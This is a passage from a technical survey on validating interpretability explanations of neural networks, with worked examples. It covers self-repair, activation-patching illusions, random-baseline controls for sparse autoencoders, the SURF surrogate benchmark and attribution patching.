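Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before computing the logits, these models divide the running sum by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the sum, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

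change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For a logit of 10, a component with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Because of it, contributions in the last layer of a language model do not add up exactly, unlike those in the penultimate layer of an ordinary image classifier.

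The replacement value also affects the rescaling. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, S was larger than S′ in about 91% of cases with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-known example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

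Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in an intact model, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and a single-ablation effect of zero. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect before and after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows, as in the test for the dog's ears.

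They graded this ranking on a scale where 1 means that every known backup outranks every other head and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.941, while the best ranking computed from the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, recovery of the backups fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed. The list of known backups somewhat favoured this method, because earlier researchers had also identified the backups by how they changed after a removal. A further test gave stronger evidence: holding the selected heads at their original outputs after removing the primary ones sharply reduced the margin.

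In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that such components switch on at all. Suppose one component adds 6 to a logit and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds. Removing the first takes away its 6 but also the later one's subtraction of 2, so the logit drops by 4. The later component, which they call a counterweight, follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though the smaller drop looks like repair.

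A graded removal can separate the two explanations, because a counterweight responds in a straight line and a component that switches on does not. Ahmad and colleagues fitted this line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the first component has its normal value and −1 when it has the value from an input with the opposite answer. "Own" is the later component's contribution at the midpoint, λ = 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. The 81 directions all promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The line held only for λ between −1 and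 1.

Both accounts can apply to the same head. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the head contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 at the midpoint. Someone who tested only the intact model would conclude that the head is dormant.

Some cancellation happens during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2. They also showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction according to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

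A tester can measure both the direct and the total effect of a concept. Rerunning the model with the later components held at their original outputs gives the direct effect, while an ordinary deletion curve gives the total effect. In the counterweight example, the direct effect is 6 and the total effect is 4, and both are correct. The difference is the response of the later layers. Most of this research removed heads, layers or neurons rather than discovered concepts, so a tester still needs to measure how strongly the network compensates for a concept in each case.

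### Mixtures that reconstruct the activation perfectly

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), where the first entry represents the muzzle and the second the ears, and the readout weights are (1, 1), so the logit is 4. With the two axes as concepts, the contributions are 3 and 1, and the deletion curve is 4, 1, 0. Another discovery method might return the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1). The activation equals the first vector, so the second contributes nothing and the curve is 4, 0, 0. Both sets reconstruct the activation exactly, but the AUC is 1.5 for the axes and 1 for the mixture.

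The mixture scores better because its second vector, (1, −1), has no effect on the logit, so its first vector, (3, 1), accounts for the whole logit in every image. For example, an activation of (1, 3) has coefficients 1 and −2, and the curve is again 4, 0, 0. Checking whether a concept points exactly along the readout weights would not detect the mixture, because (3, 1) does not point exactly along them.

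There are infinitely many such sets. In the notation of the factorisation, for any invertible k-by-k matrix M,

UVᵀ = (UM)(VM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

so the concepts in V can be recombined freely, as long as the coefficients in U change to match. The reconstruction stays the same, and so do the curve's two end points when every removed coefficient is zero. Only the values in between change.

The constraints of a discovery method rule out many of these sets, but not necessarily all. NMF does not allow the coefficient of −2, for example. But if every activation lies between the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), those two vectors satisfy NMF's constraints as well as the axes do, and they also give 4, 0, 0 for the activation (3, 1). A steep curve therefore cannot identify the model's own concepts among sets that reconstruct equally well.

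Looking at many images at once can help to choose between the axes and the directions (3, 1) and (1, −1). If some images show only a dog's muzzle, with activations such as (3, 0), we can describe them with one non-zero coefficient along the axes, but with the other two directions we need two coefficients, both 0.75. A preference for sparse descriptions then favours the axes.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from one large set, that these few can always be recovered from the activation, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations richly enough. It proves that, under these assumptions, no different set can reconstruct the activations exactly with a lower maximum number of features per input, and that a smaller set would have to use at least twice as many on some input. The theorem supports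 the search for sparse features, but it assumes that the network has such a set, which is itself in question.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Some methods learn a direction from its effect on the output, often using activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into the run on another. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful patch can create an "interpretability illusion" by working through a pathway the model does not normally use.

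Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the readout weights are (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has a readout weight of zero and the second is always zero. The direction (1, 1, 0) combines these two unused units. Patching along this direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the second run's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

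A deletion curve would fail in the same way. Projecting the direction out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing the direction gradually would give a straight line from 1 to 0, although neither unit in the direction contributes anything when the model runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Patching one learned direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the patch reduced the difference by only 13.5%. The same test lowered the effect of a direction learned in the running sum only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accept that direction as a faithful representation.

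In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", noting that the third hidden unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues call genuine, also fails the test. Part of that unit's direction has no effect on the output, because −1 on the second unit and 2 on the third cancel out in the readout. Without this part, patching along the direction has only 20% of the original effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the learned MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference still matters, because several components can contribute to the same task.

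The reply shows that the test is unreliable as a general detector, but the mismatch between the MLP direction and the whole MLP still needs an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's hidden layer would turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. Whether it is an illusion therefore depends on whether the hidden units have a special status. They think the case for an illusion is stronger in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

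In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain the mismatch without deciding which direction is genuine. They prove that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the small network, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4 along (1, 1, 0), lowers it by 4 along (1, −1, 0), and raises it by 4 through the third unit. The total is 4, which matches the effect of patching the whole activation. The first two effects normally cancel, but a method that favours large effects can select the first direction without the second.

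Their experiments support this account. On film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output of one small language model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than rewarded for a larger effect. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has an inflated effect, because it gave 140.7%, while patching the whole running sum at the same place gave 123.6%.

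The corresponding check for a deletion curve is to replace the whole activation at the same layer, using the same replacement values. If removing one concept lowers the logit much more than replacing the whole activation does, the other directions must normally lower the logit. Such opposition can be a real feature of the network, so the check does not prove that the concept is false, but it does mean that the larger effect cannot be treated as stronger evidence for the concept.

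### Refitting the concepts on other data

If many sets of concepts fit the activations, a discovery method may return a different set when a researcher changes the training data or the random seed, the number that fixes the method's random starting point. Fel and colleagues measured the effect of changing the data in 2023. They repeatedly extracted concepts from subsets of 1,000 images and paired the results one to one, using an algorithm that finds the best overall match. They then compared the paired vectors by cosine similarity. On their scale, lower values mean more stable concepts:

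| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

PCA is unstable partly because directions with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly. The low values for k-means and NMF are harder to judge because their concept vectors have no negative entries when the activations have none, so even two unrelated concepts may have a fairly high cosine similarity. Comparing matched pairs with mismatched ones would show how much of the agreement is due to this effect.

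The features an SAE finds can also change between fits. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features, but their own experiments gave more favourable results when the SAE's size or training data changed. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. They suggest that a small SAE finds the features most common in its data, so different data give lists that only partly overlap. If so, some variation is compatible with a single true set of features, but someone using one SAE still would not know which of its features would recur in others.

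An unstable set of concepts can still produce an excellent curve on every fit. For the activation (3, 1) with weights (1, 1), suppose one fit returns the vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1), and another returns (0, 1) and (1, −1). Both reconstruct the activation exactly, with a coefficient of 4 on the first vector, and both give the curve 4, 0, 0, but their top concepts are at right angles. Averaging the curves over the two fits would show no variation and make the explanation look more stable than it is.

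A comparison of two fits should cover the coefficients as well as the vectors. In this example, the top concept's coefficient is the sum of the activation's two entries in both fits, so it is strong on the same images and would probably get the same name, even though the vectors look unrelated. A tester can refit the concepts on several data splits and seeds, match them by vector, and then correlate the matched coefficients on images not used in any fit. Redrawing the curve for each fit shows whether the matched concepts also keep their ranks and their effects on the output.

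One-to-one matching can miss a concept that one fit splits into two, so unmatched concepts are worth rechecking before the tester discards them. Concepts that recur in most fits are better candidates for individual names. But recurrence doesn't prove that the network uses them, since a method could find the grass behind the St Bernard in every fit even if the network ignored it.

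## Comparing the result with random concepts and with a test that removes nothing

Removing a discovered concept may lower the output no more than removing a random direction of the same size would. A steep curve therefore needs a control, a comparison case that shows how the curve would look if a particular claim were false. Different claims need different controls:

| Control | What the tester changes | Claim it tests |
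|---|---|---|
| Random order | The order of removal | The importance scores rank these concepts better than chance |
| Reversed order | The direction of the ranking | The ranking is not back to front |
| Matched random directions | The concept vectors | The output depends on these directions more than on others of the same size |
| Random weights | The network | The concepts reflect something the network learned |

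### Random and reversed orders

Beating the reversed order is the easiest of these tests. For the network that recognises dogs by the muzzle or the ears, with the ears slightly weaker, gradient times coefficient ranks the muzzle first, the fur second and the ears last. This order gives a deletion AUC of 8.67 and the reversed order gives 9.33, so the ranking appears to work. But the average over all six orders is 8, so a random order would usually do better.

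A comparison with random orders can be made into a permutation test, where the p-value is the share of all possible orders that score at least as well as the one being tested. Four concepts have 24 orders, so even a perfect ranking cannot get a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. This limit is 0.17 with three concepts and 0.008 with five. If two of four concepts contribute equally, two orders tie for the best score and the limit rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

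Drawing more random orders does not lower this limit. Four concepts have only 24 possible orders, so a thousand random draws will include the correct one about 42 times. Using more images does not lower it either if the tester uses one ranking for the whole class, because there are still only 24 possible rankings.

With 25 concepts the problem is the opposite one. There are so many orders that a mediocre ranking can have a tiny p-value, so the tester should also report how good the ranking is. One way is to measure how far it gets from the random average to the best possible score:

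(random average − AUC) / (random average − best AUC)

For the four concepts that contribute 4, 3, 1 and 0, the random average AUC is 4 and the best is 2.25. Deleting the 3 before the 4 gives 2.5, which is 86% of the way from the random average to the best. The best AUC is known exactly only in the penultimate layer, so in earlier layers the tester can use only the best order found so far.

### Random directions and random weights

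Comparing with random orders does not test the concepts themselves, because even a random set of directions has a best order. Testing the concepts requires replacing them with other, comparable directions.

The size of the edit matters most when comparing a concept with a random direction. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given activation. If the activation has length 20, projecting out a random direction moves it by about 0.4, while removing a discovered concept might move it by 4. The concept would then probably beat the random direction simply because its edit is larger, so the tester should scale the random edit to the same length.

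A sparse concept's average effect depends on how often it is active. A latent that is active on 1% of inputs and lowers the logit by 2 on each of them has an average effect of 0.02, so a random direction that lowers the logit by 0.05 on every input would look more important. Applying the random edit only to the inputs where the latent is active makes the comparison fair.

The tester can draw many random directions, so a small sample is not a problem here. If none of 99 matched directions lowers the logit as much as the concept does, the p-value is 1/100. To test a whole set of concepts, the tester can draw a random set of the same size, fit its coefficients, rank its directions with the same importance score and plot its curve.

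A more specific control removes only the component that is supposed to improve a method. Akash and colleagues did this with LAD, which fixes the concept coefficients using names from a language model. When ordinary NMF learned the coefficients instead, accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 (higher is better in their convention). This is better evidence for the language-based coefficients than LAD's lead over other methods, which differ from it in several ways.

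The last control in the table tests whether the concepts depend on what the network learned. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues gave a ResNet-50v2 random weights and extracted the three most important concepts for the class "chain saw". These concepts mostly reflected colour, whereas those from the trained network included the saw blade, the engine and a tree trunk. Fel and colleagues concluded that CRAFT had passed the check.

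The check is useful because a method that only grouped similar-looking patches would return much the same concepts for both networks. But it covered one class, relied on looking at example images and did not include a curve. Drawing curves for both networks would be worthwhile because the optimality theorem holds whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network can produce a well-ordered curve. If the two curves look alike once each is divided by its starting logit, their shape is not evidence of learning.

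### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one of these parts was random:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
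- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

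They used four measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. For probing, they measured how well a classifier could detect a concept, such as sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. For causal editing, they replaced latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The causal editing score is the average of how well the edit changed the intended fact and how well it preserved the others.

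For BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, with about 160 latents active at a time, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

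The most striking result, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, comes from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction at the 0.8 limit is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. A latent that starts out unrelated to a real feature can therefore end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, about 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

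Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a latent may not need one to be useful. Their tests with tighter limits suggest that small movements matter a great deal. Causal editing scored 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, and 0.56 with comparable directions that could not move at all. Allowing this small movement closed about three quarters of the gap between the fixed directions and the fully trained SAE.

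Fully trained SAEs may not move much further. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training and eventually rose to 0.86. At the 5% mark, most directions were still close to where they started. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn mostly through small adjustments. If so, the soft-frozen SAE is nearly the same as a trained one, and we should expect them to tie.

The fully frozen versions are better controls, though half of each is still trained. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Good scores with a frozen decoder therefore show that these two measures don't require learned directions. They don't show that random latents are interpretable, because the encoder is still trained.

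Causal editing also has a high baseline, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail on the target fact but preserve all the others. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527, so at that layer the measure barely separates a working SAE from a useless one.

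The conclusion that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Across three seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs.

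Their synthetic test supports this more directly, because the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is usual in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

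A method can thus reconstruct well while finding very few of the true features. TopK did better, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The synthetic features were also independent of one another, unlike those in a real network, but a further test with correlated features gave the same ordering, with TopK ahead.

The study did not include attribution curves, but the same control works for them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data as the new SAE and comparing the scores one measure at a time. A tester can add the deletion curve to those measures. Each SAE in their experiments took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so most groups that train their own SAEs can run the control. Testers should draw the frozen decoder with the same covariance as the activations, because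 this raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 and so makes the comparison more demanding.

### A test that removes nothing

All these controls still edit activations. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, which Kumar and Ahuja published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, proposes to avoid editing altogether. They object that no value is known to be the right replacement for a deleted concept. A value such as zero may disturb other concepts, and averaging over realistic values takes a lot of computation. They also object that deletion may produce unrealistic activations. They point to earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so that an explanation based on those inputs would have missed the model's reliance on a feature it should not have used.

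Their alternative, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), tries to calculate the model's output from the explanation alone. A surrogate is the function that does this calculation. For class c, SURF multiplies each concept's coefficient u by its importance score α and adds the results:

ŷ_c = b_c + Σ_k α_{c,k} u_{c,k}

Here b_c is the constant that the final layer adds for the class. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be this simple because anyone reading the explanation would have to do the same calculation. A complicated surrogate could predict the output well without showing the reader how the concepts lead to it.

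SURF has two error measures, one for logits and one for probabilities. For N images and C classes,

SURF_MAE = (1/NC) Σ_x Σ_c |y_c − ŷ_c|

SURF_EMD = (1/2N) Σ_x Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|

The first is the average error of a logit. The second is how much probability would have to move between classes for the two predictions to match. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, the second measure is 0.2.

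The two measures can disagree. If every predicted logit is too high by 3, the first error is 3, but the second is 0 because the probabilities do not change. Both measures include every class, whereas a deletion curve usually tracks only one class.

### The check with random explanations

To test SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The first, "perfect" explanation gave each class one concept, with the direction of the class's weight vector in the final layer as the concept's direction and the vector's length as its importance. The second kept those directions but used random importances. The third used random directions and random importances. Error should increase from each explanation to the next.

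They compared SURF with two older surrogate measures. One came with ICE, an NMF-based discovery method, and runs the classifier on the reconstructed activation. The other is the ConceptSHAP completeness test, with its trained decoder. The probability errors, averaged over ten seeds, were:

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
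| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF gave the expected order, but its perfect score follows from its definition. Multiplying the length of a weight vector by the activation's projection onto it gives the logit without its constant term, so the surrogate here is the final layer itself.

ICE's measure ignores importance scores, so random importances could not affect it. This is a flaw only if the measure is supposed to judge the whole explanation, since it worked correctly as a check on the reconstruction. ConceptSHAP's result is stranger because random concepts did far better than perfect ones. The perfect concept values equal the logits up to scale and a constant, so a well-trained decoder should have been able to use them. The failure may be partly due to how the decoder was trained.

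The check also doesn't separate the effect of randomness from the effect of scale. Kumar and Ahuja drew the random importances between 0 and 1, regardless of the lengths of the real weight vectors. With these importances, the surrogate still chose the same top class as the model for 97.5% of images, but its probability error was almost as large as with everything random. This suggests that the predicted logits were mostly too small, which spreads the probability over many classes. Shuffling the real importances among the classes would have kept their scale and tested only whether each was attached to the right concept.

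Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion curves because of their two objections and leave them out of the experiments. A deletion curve would probably have separated the perfect concepts from the random ones, since removing a class's own weight direction reduces its logit to the constant in one step. It could not have detected the random importances, because with one concept per class there is nothing to rank. The experiment therefore shows problems with two other surrogates but provides no evidence about deletion.

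SURF also works only in the final linear layer, as its paper acknowledges, and the objection about unrealistic activations is weakest there. The objection is more serious for earlier layers and for deleted pixels, but SURF offers no replacement for tests on earlier layers, and it tests a different part of the network than pixel deletion does.

### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only one not yet mentioned, finds directions by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. The SAE learned 505 concepts for all the classes together and used five at a time. On the ResNet-50, the results were:

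| Method | Logit error (MAE) | Probability error (EMD) | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but SURF has no agreed threshold for faithfulness, and the SAE's error of 0.195 is less than a quarter of the 0.883 for a random explanation. The ranking of the methods also depends on the classifier. The SAE had the lowest probability error on two other classifiers as well, but ICE had a lower error than MCD on VGG11 (0.616 against 0.738) and a higher one on InceptionV3 (0.595 against 0.327).

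They also tested the methods on two other tasks. On predicting attributes of celebrity faces, only MCD, the SAE and ICE did clearly better than chance. On estimating a person's age, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the large errors. First, most methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF applies those concepts to every image. So for any one image, 100 of the 101 predicted logits come from concepts found in images of other classes. Second, most methods either don't require the concepts to account for the whole logit, or account for it only by including a leftover part that cannot be shown to a user.

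The units of the importance scores are probably a third reason. SURF requires scores that measure how much the logit rises per unit of a concept, and some methods' scores are not meant to measure that. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance. Suppose three concepts each have a coefficient of 2 and contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a logit of 10. Their Sobol indices are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. SURF multiplies each index by the coefficient of 2 and predicts a logit of 2, although the concepts reconstruct the logit exactly and the ranking is correct. ICE's TCAV scores, which are shares of images, have the same problem.

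For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the final layer's weights, which puts them in the right units. This choice may explain part of the two methods' lead over CRAFT and ICE. A reader who is shown only coefficients and scores has no obvious way to combine them other than SURF's. But the benchmark would be more informative if it also reported the error after multiplying each method's scores by one fitted constant. The size of the fall in error would suggest how much of it came from the units rather than from the concepts or their relative importance.

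Units may also help to explain why CRAFT and ICE rank differently between studies. In Akash and colleagues' tests on photographs of the retina, CRAFT had a deletion score of 0.850 and ICE only 0.455. In SURF, ICE does better on probability error, though CRAFT does slightly better on logit error. Deletion uses the concepts' scores only to rank them, so the size of those scores doesn't matter. The two studies also used different networks, images and numbers of concepts, so they do not directly contradict each other.

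### MCD and HU-MCD reassessed

The clearest disagreement is over HU-MCD, which Grobrügge and colleagues found more faithful than MCD when they deleted concepts from images. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD also scores better under SURF, as the table shows. But when Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, both methods improved and MCD overtook HU-MCD, so the earlier finding holds only for explanations with few concepts.

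The calculation behind SURF helps to explain what it compares here. For these two methods, the importance of a direction v is its product with the class's weight vector w. Multiplying by the coefficients and adding up gives w times the reconstructed activation, so the error for each class is

y − ŷ = w · (a − reconstruction)

This is the part of the logit that lies outside the concepts. It is nonzero because Kumar and Ahuja left out MCD's leftover subspace, which a user could not interpret. SURF therefore measures how much of the output the concepts cover together. Mixing the directions with one another would not change the score, as long as they still reconstructed the same activations.

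The pixel test instead measures how quickly the network fails when the regions assigned to the top concepts are removed. HU-MCD could separate those regions better while MCD covers more of the activation once it has enough concepts. HU-MCD also discovers its concepts from separate image segments, and directions found that way may fit whole images less well. Neither explanation has been tested. Since a concept in both methods can have several dimensions, a fairer comparison would match the total number of directions as well as the number of concepts.

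Vielhaben and colleagues found earlier that MCD beat ACE on pixel deletion. SURF's benchmark did not include ACE, so whether that result holds remains open.

### Reading the curve, the controls and the surrogate together

The tester should run the controls first, because a low surrogate error does not validate a ranking that does no better than a random order. The surrogate should then use the same layer, images and concepts as the curve. If its error is large, the tester should fit the single constant before concluding that the concepts are at fault, and check whether the error comes from the class being explained or from the others.

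| Better than random orders? | Better than matched random directions? | Surrogate error | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Small | The output depends on these concepts, the ranking is informative, and together they account for most of the output |
| Yes | Yes | Large | The concepts matter, but they leave out much of the output or their scores do not give its size |
| Yes | No | Small or large | The ranking suits this set, but a random set would do about as well |
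| No | Yes | Small | The concepts account for the output, but the ranking adds nothing, perhaps because they contribute equally |
| No | No | Small | The set covers the output as a whole, with no evidence for these particular concepts or their order |
| No | No | Large | The explanation has no support from any of the tests |

When one method does better on a curve and another does better on a surrogate, the tester should first compare them using the same number of directions, covering the same classes. If the results still disagree, the curve supports only the claim that removing the first method's top concepts has more effect, and the surrogate supports only the claim that the second method's concepts and scores reproduce more of the output.

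## Validating sparse autoencoder features in language models

For an image classifier with 25 concepts per class, scoring every concept by occlusion takes only 25 extra runs per image. SAEs in a language model have far more latents, and each can be active at any token position. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained 19 SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the small language model Pythia-70M. By their reported averages, about 1,900 latents are active at each token, so ablating every active latent separately would take about 19,000 runs for a ten-token prompt. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients and rerun the model only for selected latents.

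### Attribution patching

The estimate, called attribution patching, follows from the definition of a gradient. Let a be the activation at one layer and token position, and m(a) the output of interest, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Latent i adds f_i v_i to the activation, where f_i is its coefficient and v_i its direction. Ablating it with a replacement value r changes the activation by δ = (r − f_i)v_i. For a small change,

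m(a + δ) ≈ m(a) + δ · ∇m(a)

so the estimated effect of the ablation is

(r − f_i) × (v_i · ∇m(a))

The estimated change in the output is the replacement value minus the latent's coefficient, times the rate at which the output changes along the latent's direction. If the coefficient is 2, the replacement value is 0.5 and the rate is 0.3, the estimate is (0.5 − 2) × 0.3 = −0.45. With a replacement value of zero, the formula is the familiar gradient times coefficient with its sign reversed, because it estimates the change in the output from removing the latent instead of the latent's contribution.

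One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all layers and positions. Marks and colleagues also needed two forward passes, one on the original input and one on the input that supplied the replacement values, so three passes replaced thousands of ablations.

The approximation ignores curvature, so it can fail when the edit is large. Suppose the output is m = f/(1 + f), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. At f = 3 the output is 0.75 and the gradient is 1/16. Reducing f slightly, from 3 to 2.7, lowers the output by 0.020, close to the estimate of 0.019. Reducing f to zero lowers the output by 0.75, but the estimate is only 3/16, or about 0.19. Another latent with a linear contribution of 0.3 would rank above this one, although removing it lowers the output by less than half as much.

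Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along the path from the original value to the replacement value. The exact average here is 0.25, and multiplying it by the edit of 3 gives the correct drop of 0.75. In practice, researchers average over a few points, and the choice of points matters:

| Method | Drop when f goes from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Real ablation | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.19 |
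| Integrated gradients, ten points starting at 0 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, midpoints of ten equal intervals | 0.74 |

Marks and colleagues used ten points that included the replacement value but not the original one. This function is steepest at the replacement value and flattest at the original, so the estimate is too high.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with real ablations on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the early layers' running sum. Integrated gradients were much closer there, so they used them for their main experiments. The extra computation was acceptable in a small model, but it grows with the number of points and with the depth of the network, because latents in successive layers need separate passes.

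Both methods estimate the effect of ablating one latent on its own, so a latent that has a duplicate or a backup in a later layer will rank low even if the estimate is perfect.

### The share of behaviour preserved or destroyed

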